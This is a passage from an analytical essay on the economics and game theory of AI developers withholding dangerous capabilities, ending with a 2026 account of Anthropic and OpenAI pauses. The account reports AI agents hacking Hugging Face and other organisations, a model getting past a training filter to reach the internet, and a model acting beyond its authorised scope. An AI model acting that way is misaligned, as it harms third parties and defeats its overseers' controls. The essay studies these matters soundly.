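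|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Rivals | 0 | +90 | 0 |
| Users | −400 | −40 | −400 |
| People at risk of harm | +700 | +70 | +300 |
| Society | +200 | +20 | −200 |

The developer loses $100 million whether or not users switch to rivals, so it can't tell from its own accounts whether withholding the capability does any good. When 90% of the use moves to rivals, $90 million of the developer's loss becomes other companies' profit, so it isn't a loss to society. When nobody can switch, society loses more than the developer does, because users also lose $400 million in benefits.

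Switching affects how much society gains or loses, but not whether it gains. That depends on whether *h* is greater than *p* + *s*, and *h* is by far the hardest of the three to estimate. A 1% chance of a $70 billion disaster has an expected cost of $700 million, which makes withholding worthwhile when *r* is 0. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected cost is $350 million and withholding does more harm than good. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about whether to withhold, because neither can measure a half-point difference in the probability.

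In this model, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would be too cautious, because it receives only a fifth of the benefits. With *h* at 300, it would withhold the capability to avoid paying $300 million for $100 million in profit, and society would lose a net $200 million. The developer's choice would match society's if it paid for a fifth of the harm.

### How little of the value innovators keep

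A fifth may be too high an estimate of the innovator's share. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators captured only around 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century, according to Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) in *What is Generative AI Worth?* Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, again found a tiny share, this time for American business outside farming.

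If a $100 million profit were 3% of a capability's value, that value would be about $3.3 billion. Withholding the capability would then make sense only if the expected harm exceeded $3.3 billion, so $700 million would no longer be nearly enough. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over a whole economy, and some capabilities are worth much less to the public than a typical innovation. Innovators also keep so little partly because competitors copy them and drive prices down. Where that happens, *r* is high, and users lose little when one company stops selling.

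Surveys give a more direct estimate of what users gain from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month in exchange for one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500, which differed from user to user. They estimated how many users would refuse at each price and used that to calculate the average value of a month's access, which was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying by twelve months and by the number of adult users gives an annual consumer surplus of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026.

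The estimate has since risen to $183 billion for July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* The increase after March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly. In a newspaper article quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated $97 billion for 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

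These figures suggest that *s* is many times *p*, especially since revenue is more than profit. But the survey asked about losing every AI tool at once, which is like setting *r* to 0 for the whole industry. A user who loses one capability from one company loses far less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of different tools, or between people who used several tools and people who used one. They say the second result may mean that the tools are close substitutes for the average user. A single developer that holds back therefore probably destroys only a small part of the total surplus, unless it offers something that nobody else can.

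The value is also very unevenly spread. The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% of respondents refused even $500. That 12% accounts for at least $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. The researchers capped the value of each person's access at $500, so the true average could be higher. But people don't always do what they say they would in a survey. The survey also leaves out companies' profits and any harm to third parties, so it estimates *s* but not *p* or *h*.

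### How long to wait

A developer can release a withheld capability later, so the practical question is often how long to wait. Formal work on this question mostly concerns AI as a whole, and its answers range from launching immediately to waiting for decades.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology is, and some of the sectors using it can't switch back. Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. A sector should adopt the new technology when

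this year's gain in output > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss from being stuck

In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back to the old one, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If it grows by 3.8%, the best policy takes almost 60.

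A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology, which makes being stuck with it worse. The delay falls mainly on the most dangerous uses. By the same rule, the least harmful sectors in the example should switch sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of about 18 with the slower one.

The case for such long delays depends on the damage being greater than the benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman find that in sectors where the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth should speed up adoption. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. If people mostly discover misuse by seeing it happen on a small scale, they learn less from a long wait.

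Companies in this model adopt the technology too early because each considers only part of the damage it causes. But Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that a company keeps the full value of what it produces, which amounts to setting *s* to zero. If Nordhaus is even roughly right, this assumption leaves out most of the benefits. Real companies ignore both harm to strangers, which makes them release capabilities too readily, and their users' surplus, which makes them give capabilities up too readily.

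Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, models a more extreme danger, in which AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of human extinction. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare decides how long to keep using it. That decision depends heavily on how much people still value extra consumption as they get richer.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption, because the 10% gain then outweighs the 1% chance of losing everything. Suppose this ratio starts at six. If a 10% rise in consumption is worth the same to people however rich they are (log utility), the ratio rises by 0.1 a year and reaches ten after 40 years, by which time the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. If extra consumption loses value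 faster as people get richer (relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the ratio reaches ten after about four and a half years, and the cumulative risk is only about 4%. Both assumptions are reasonable, so the model alone can't be used to determine how much risk is acceptable.

In Jones's model, the planner can't make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds that possibility to the model. The original code had an error. In the corrected version, released in August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

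The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also makes people live longer, as Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes when summarising Jones. Bostrom's own model makes longer life the main benefit. He considers only people who are already alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) goes well, it cures ageing and they live another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

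(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

A launch at 97% risk would still be foolish if waiting made it safer. Bostrom calculates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. At 10% progress, the risk falls by a tenth each year. In the last two columns, he discounts future years of life by 3% a year.

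| Starting risk | 1% progress a year | 10% progress a year | 1% progress, 3% discounting | 10% progress, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | Launch now | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 29 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 76 years | 15.8 years |

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is often after developers have built the system and before they fully deploy it. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing about it, and he expects safety to improve fastest in the first few months. That would favour withholding a capability over never training it. But Bostrom assumes this early burst of progress in his model, and a dangerous system could be stolen once a developer has finished it.

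Counting only living people greatly affects the results. One critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says this obviously shouldn't be the basis for society's decisions. The reply is that governments already use a narrower basis, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. That describes governments fairly, but it is a weak defence of ignoring future generations. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be right if future people count and waiting makes extinction less likely. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that delay prolongs exposure to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that superintelligence might reduce. On his account, waiting tends to lower the total risk if AI risk is high compared with all other risks combined. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as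 mostly favouring haste and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

These models are more useful for identifying what matters than for setting a date. They also leave out customers who switch to another developer, because each model has either a single decision-maker or a single firm in each sector. Bostrom does warn that a pause in one place may push work towards less scrupulous developers, which could easily reverse the small model's result. With *h* at 700 and *r* at 0.9, society gains 20 from one developer's restraint, but the gain disappears if the rivals' version is just over 3% more harmful. Rivals may also change their plans in response, which the small model doesn't include.

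### Cyber defence

The small model as it stands doesn't fit a capability for finding software flaws, because it counts the harm to people who don't use the capability but not the protection they get from it. When a bank uses AI to find and fix a flaw, its customers are safer, and when a programmer does the same for widely used free software, everyone who runs it is safer. Neither benefit is part of *s*, because the people who receive it aren't the AI developer's customers.

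The simplest fix is to define *h* as the harm attackers cause minus the harm defenders prevent. Suppose attackers would cause $700 million of harm with the capability, and defenders would use it to prevent $300 million of harm to other people. Then *h* is $400 million instead of $700 million. With *r* at 0, withholding the capability from everyone costs society $100 million, whereas society would have gained $200 million if defenders had protected only themselves.

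A single value of *r* is also misleading, because attackers and defenders may switch at different rates. Suppose legitimate customers provide all the profit and surplus, so their use is worth $800 million: $100 million in profit, $400 million in surplus and $300 million in protection for others.

| Share of legitimate use that moves to rivals | Share of attackers' use that moves to rivals | Legitimate value lost | Harm avoided | Result for society |
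|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 400 | 70 | Loses 330 |
| 90% | 50% | 80 | 350 | Gains 270 |

It isn't obvious which row is more realistic. Criminals can ignore licence terms and switch suppliers without the compliance approval that may take a hospital or bank months. But a large company can afford a rival's best model, while many criminals are unskilled and use whatever is easiest to get. If only one developer has the capability, neither group can switch at first, and both rows become more relevant as rivals catch up.

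The research on delay doesn't settle the matter either. Acemoglu and Lensman list AI-aided cyberattacks among the dangers, but in their model the damage falls only on sectors that have adopted the new technology. A hospital that refuses to use AI would be safe in the model, but in reality criminals could still use AI to attack it, so delay by defenders can increase the damage. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong comes closer to covering this problem, since it includes longer exposure to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have reduced.

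When a developer withholds a new model, attackers can still use the older models they already have. Defenders get more time before attackers have something better, but they have to look for flaws during that time without the best tool for finding them. Defenders would be better off if the developer gave only them access to the new model in the meantime.

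## Why competition punishes a developer that holds back alone

A developer that withholds a dangerous capability keeps most of its customers if its rivals hold back too, but may lose many of them if they don't. Economists study this kind of choice as a game, in which each player's best decision can depend on what the others do.

### Two developers and one capability

Suppose two developers have each built the same dangerous capability, and each must decide whether to ship it before learning the other's decision. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything a developer cares about, including profit, market position and its own losses from a disaster. In each cell, the first number is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

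| | B holds back | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | −1, 6 |
| A ships | 6, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by shipping and 4 by holding back. If B ships, A gets 1 by shipping and −1 by holding back. Shipping is better for A by 2 either way, and the same is true for B. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which both ship and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

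More trust between the developers wouldn't help, because A would do better by shipping even if it were certain that B would hold back. The same is true for B, so neither has a reason to keep a promise of restraint unless something outside the game, such as a legal penalty, makes shipping less attractive.

Now suppose a developer that ships alone gets 3.5 instead of 6, perhaps because everyone would blame it for any accident. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, because it gets 4 rather than 3.5. If B ships, A still does better by shipping. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. Mutual restraint needs no enforcement here, because neither developer gains by breaking a promise that the other keeps, but each has to believe that the other will hold back.

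That can still be a lot to ask. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

4*p* − (1 − *p*) > 3.5*p* + (1 − *p*)

which is true only if *p* is above 80%. A developer that is 75% sure of its rival should ship.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the general form of this inequality to identify five things that help companies cooperate: more trust, a better result from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from holding back alone, a smaller gain from shipping alone, and a worse result when everyone ships. In the assurance game, if the payoff for holding back alone were 0 instead of −1, a developer would need to be only 67% sure that its rival would hold back too.

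A worse result when everyone ships can make lone restraint rational, though. If the payoff for shipping alone is 6 again, but both developers get −2 when both ship, a developer that expects its rival to ship does better to hold back, because −1 is better than −2. Each developer would still prefer the other to be the one that holds back. More trust makes things worse in this case, because a developer that is sure its rival will hold back will ship.

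It isn't obvious whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. But he describes each as unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage, which sounds more like an assurance game. Much depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first.

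Developers also make this choice repeatedly, which helps. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each holds back until the other ships, then ships forever. Shipping first gains a developer 2 once and costs it 3 in every later year. If each year counts for *d* times as much as the year before, holding back is better when

3*d* / (1 − *d*) > 2

or when *d* is above 0.4. A company would have to be extremely impatient to fail this test. If the rival takes an extra year to find out, *d* has to be above 0.63. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single round, with little time to build trust or retaliate.

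### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives the payoffs from a simple model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which gives every team a payoff of 0. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, so *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

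Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds *x* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If the teams mind losing only half as much, two teams take every precaution and five run a 60% risk. A higher *µ* also reduces the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

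Knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reports a more mixed result for states racing to build a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Overall, the race is less risky when every state's capability is public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead is nearly enough to decide the winner.

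In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The paper contrasts this with races between highly hostile competitors. AI companies are presumably less hostile to each other than rival states are, so this is mildly encouraging for a company that is well ahead.

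Experiments with people are less encouraging. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar race, where a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe choice increases the company's risk of losing everything at the end. Only that company bears the risk, so the game leaves out harm to everyone else. The game is also weak evidence about how a company's board would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

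### When rivals can see each other and respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time, and each can see the other's actions. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is a firm's maximum development speed. If the more capable firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate *a* and falls with its rival's capability at rate *b*.

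The outcome depends on the disaster risk from racing, which Fudenberg and Koh convert into an equivalent constant rate. The last column uses their example of *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5. "Pacing" means slowing to the speed of safety research.

| Disaster risk from racing | Stable behaviour | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
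| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Pacing | Above 1 |

When the risk is low, the firms make more money by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma. The public might still face one, because the firms count only their own lost profits. When the risk is in the middle range, the firms are in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a risk of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The firm ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. A company with any other reason for caution might accept a loss that small. When the risk is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

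The prisoner's dilemma disappears in this model because a firm that breaks away gets almost no head start before its rival reacts. It comes back if firms can hide their internal models. In the middle range, pacing then lasts only if a rival finds out about a breakaway soon enough. Firms' ability to react also explains why information is helpful here but harmful in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the teams can't respond to what they learn.

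*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries could favour a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, a country gets 1 if it wins the race safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely. Suppose two countries are level and a disaster would leave both with nothing. One country could race alone, which would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 73% but create a 15% chance of disaster. Racing would be worthwhile only if *W* were above about 0.55. A government should therefore prefer to pause if it thinks losing would be almost as good as winning, but not if it expects the winner to dominate the world.

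### How much one developer's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on lone restraint. He models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The companies compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each accepts another month of delay only if it would reduce the cumulative risk by at least

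*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*q*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *k* is how strongly an early finish improves a company's odds of winning, and *q* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *k* = 7.5% and *q* = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. A rule that slowed all three equally would leave their odds of winning unchanged, so the companies together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

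| | Share of computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All three slow down | 0.06% | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves 27% of what the common rule would, and its rivals also slow down somewhat. But Gan shows that if the prize is small compared with what each company earns anyway, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up.

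The exact figures deserve little confidence. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *k* so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore isn't evidence that real companies race this hard. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the required monthly reduction falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, which is still about seven times what the companies would require together. Gan also leaves out revenue from customers, so the model doesn't count lost sales, which are often the most immediate cost of withholding a capability.

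More competitors make restraint harder. With two companies, each requires a reduction of 5% for a month's delay, and with four, each requires 10.6%. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn similarly find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed. Gan's most unusual result is that the companies would slow to the common pace if each published all its discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

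### What lets one developer hold back for longer

A lead most directly helps a developer hold back. When every team in *Racing to the Precipice* knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*. With *e* at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is ahead by 0.6 chooses 0.6. But holding back can use up the lead. A company six months ahead that stops development for six months has no lead left. Withholding a finished model uses up less of the lead, because the company can keep improving the model while its rivals catch up with the version it sells. A leader may also be able to persuade a rival to hold back by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes pacts in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up a dangerous technology. When the rewards for being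 ahead are high, these pacts work only for some sizes of lead.

A developer that holds back has more time if its customers find it hard or expensive to switch. If 5% of them leave each month, it loses about a quarter of them in six months. If 20% leave each month, it loses about three quarters. However, as Askell and colleagues point out, barriers to switching also make it more valuable to win customers first. These barriers protect an established developer that holds back, but they give a newer one more reason to ship early.

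Buyers who will pay more for a developer they trust could make up some of the lost revenue, but only if they can recognise a safer product. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers can't evaluate. Buyers who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one have no reason to pay the careful one more. Even buyers who can tell the difference may not pay extra to protect strangers.

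The models differ on how much patient owners would help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patience favours pacing if the danger grows as the race goes on, because patient firms give more weight to later risks. In Gan's model, patience hardly matters, because nearly all the pressure comes from competition. Even if owners didn't mind waiting at all, the monthly reduction they required would fall only from 8.3% to 7.5%. The owners of AI companies may also be getting less patient. Martin reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety concerns would delay its sale. AI stocks fell that week, after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a registration statement that Anthropic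 filed on 26 October, a step companies take before a public sale.

Scarce computing power can make restraint cheaper. A developer that is already turning customers away can refuse a request and use the capacity to serve someone else. If the refused request would have earned $5 and the replacement earns $4, refusing costs $1. Rivals that are also short of computing power can't take on many of its customers. But scarcity also increases the reward for getting ahead. Askell and colleagues note that an early leader can secure hardware and researchers before its competitors. Making computing power cheaper might not help either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power.

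### The race to the top

Competition can also reward caution, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wants AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

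In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer's payoff is 2 higher if it ships than if it holds back. Holding back would therefore be the better choice if it attracted recruits and goodwill worth more than 2, which is plausible in an industry that competes fiercely for researchers.

Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's safety practices. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praises both commitments but says neither company has delivered the full access it promised. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which could give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters.

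The argument is weaker for capability restraint, because a company that copies a rival's decision to withhold a capability loses sales, while one that lets evaluators in can keep selling everything it sold before.

A more basic objection is that leading the field also speeds it up. Amodei accepts this, but he says a company can do more to raise other companies' standards from the front, and he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks the better practices don't justify that race, because he considers even the best of them badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks this is less effective.

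The formal models give this objection some support. In Gan's model, adding a third company to a race between two raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. But his companies are identical, so the model doesn't cover a newcomer that is more careful than the others or whose practices spread. It also leaves out where the newcomer's researchers would otherwise have worked. If they would have joined its rivals, the newcomer may have sped up the race by less than the model implies.

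Amodei doesn't rely on the race to the top to slow development. In September, Anthropic committed on its own to outside evaluators, but he said limits on the pace of progress would require companies to coordinate, and some forms of coordination would need government support. By November, he had reported further voluntary steps by Anthropic and called for legislation that would include speed limits.

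## What AI companies gave up in 2026 and what it cost them

In models of competition, a developer rarely holds back for long while its rivals carry on. Anthropic and OpenAI held back anyway in 2026, by pausing training, delaying releases or keeping finished models from most customers. Both say this was expensive, and they are probably right, but the cost is hard to find in revenue figures or share prices. Several pauses also followed incidents that left the company little choice.

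| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of its Mythos models | About four months | Cyber safeguards weren't ready |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
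| OpenAI, September | Training of its most powerful models | Until it had better safeguards | A model got unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Precaution |
| Anthropic, November | General release of some advanced models | Until safeguards improve | Risk of misuse |
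| Anthropic, November | Use of new models in capability research | 14 days for each model | Time to examine the model |

### A weaker promise and a four-month wait

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its self-imposed rules on the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The policy included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate, but a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

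This is close to what *Racing to the Precipice* predicts. In its model, a team that knows its rivals' capabilities takes only as much care as its lead allows. Whether the old pledge did any good depends on which game the companies are playing. In an assurance game, a believable promise to pause could have encouraged rivals to pause too. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals would only have learned from it that they could win Anthropic's customers.

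Anthropic still held back models after dropping the pledge. Amodei says the company first had Mythos-class models that same month but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

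Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked AI safety bill. He listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, including the Mythos delay and turning away firms under Chinese control. He also said the company's biological safeguards were so strict that biologists joked about them and rivals used them as a selling point for their own products.

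The Mythos delay is the year's clearest case of a developer giving up something its customers wanted, and it used up a good part of Anthropic's lead. Constantin notes that in October, Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had comparable models of its own, so most customers couldn't buy them for at least half the time that Anthropic was clearly ahead of GLM in this skill.

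### Pauses after the summer's incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists both disclosures among the year's incidents.

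OpenAI responded by stopping part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic then became the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. It had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two companies' pauses.

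OpenAI paused again in September, this time for its most powerful models, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past a filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI gave no date for resuming and said it first had to be confident in additional safeguards.

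It is hard to tell from these pauses how much restraint costs a company. The cost is what the company would have earned by carrying on as before, minus what it earned by pausing. A company whose agents have just broken into another company may face lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so stopping for two weeks may cost it little and could easily save it money.

OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Few customers want an agent that enters systems they told it to leave alone. Part of what OpenAI gave up was therefore an unfinished product, and it may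 earn back much of the money when it fixes the fault. Anthropic couldn't expect the same with Mythos, because customers wanted the skill it was withholding.

### Anthropic's decisions in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He considers a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

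Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). It is also building computing systems that better protect its models' weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Smaller research projects are continuing.

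According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that hadn't met the standards it considers necessary for more capable systems, and separately limited its employees' use of one model while testing continued. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the postponed launches to weak safeguards against misuse.

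The third decision is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and that Amodei calls the rule an experiment. If a company trained a model like this every ten weeks, its capability researchers would be without the newest one for a fifth of the time. They could still use the previous model, so they would lose only the difference in capability between the two.

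Even so, Anthropic isn't slow by its own recent standards. A few weeks earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At double speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to.

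### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October, about a month before these announcements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company would let in outside evaluators on its own, but would take any other measure, including slowing frontier development, only if it applied across the industry. He also found that the business plan centred on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

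According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in the risk section of the same prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, which makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they weren't warned. The warning therefore doesn't show that Anthropic expected to lose much.

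These statements are compatible if Anthropic will accept a delay of a few weeks on its own but not a permanent limit on its speed. The November decisions mostly fit this reading. The training delay is temporary, and the 14-day wait, though it applies to every new frontier model, is short and experimental. Amodei wants legislation to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, on everyone. Still, even a short wait slows the research that the prospectus described as essential to the business, so Anthropic went slightly further on its own in November than Mowshowitz had expected in October.

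Anthropic also described its costs differently to different readers. On 21 October, Amodei defended the company against a critic by publicly listing expensive decisions it had made. Its prospectus followed five days later and, in Mowshowitz's view, downplayed the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. Investors and safety advocates want to hear opposite things about these costs, which is a reason to doubt both accounts.

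Anthropic's listing may not have weakened its ability to bear a loss. Mowshowitz says the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, which makes it hard for other shareholders to force a release. He puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale, which raised another $81 billion. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and it presumably has to pay most of that even if its next model is late.

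### Looking for the cost

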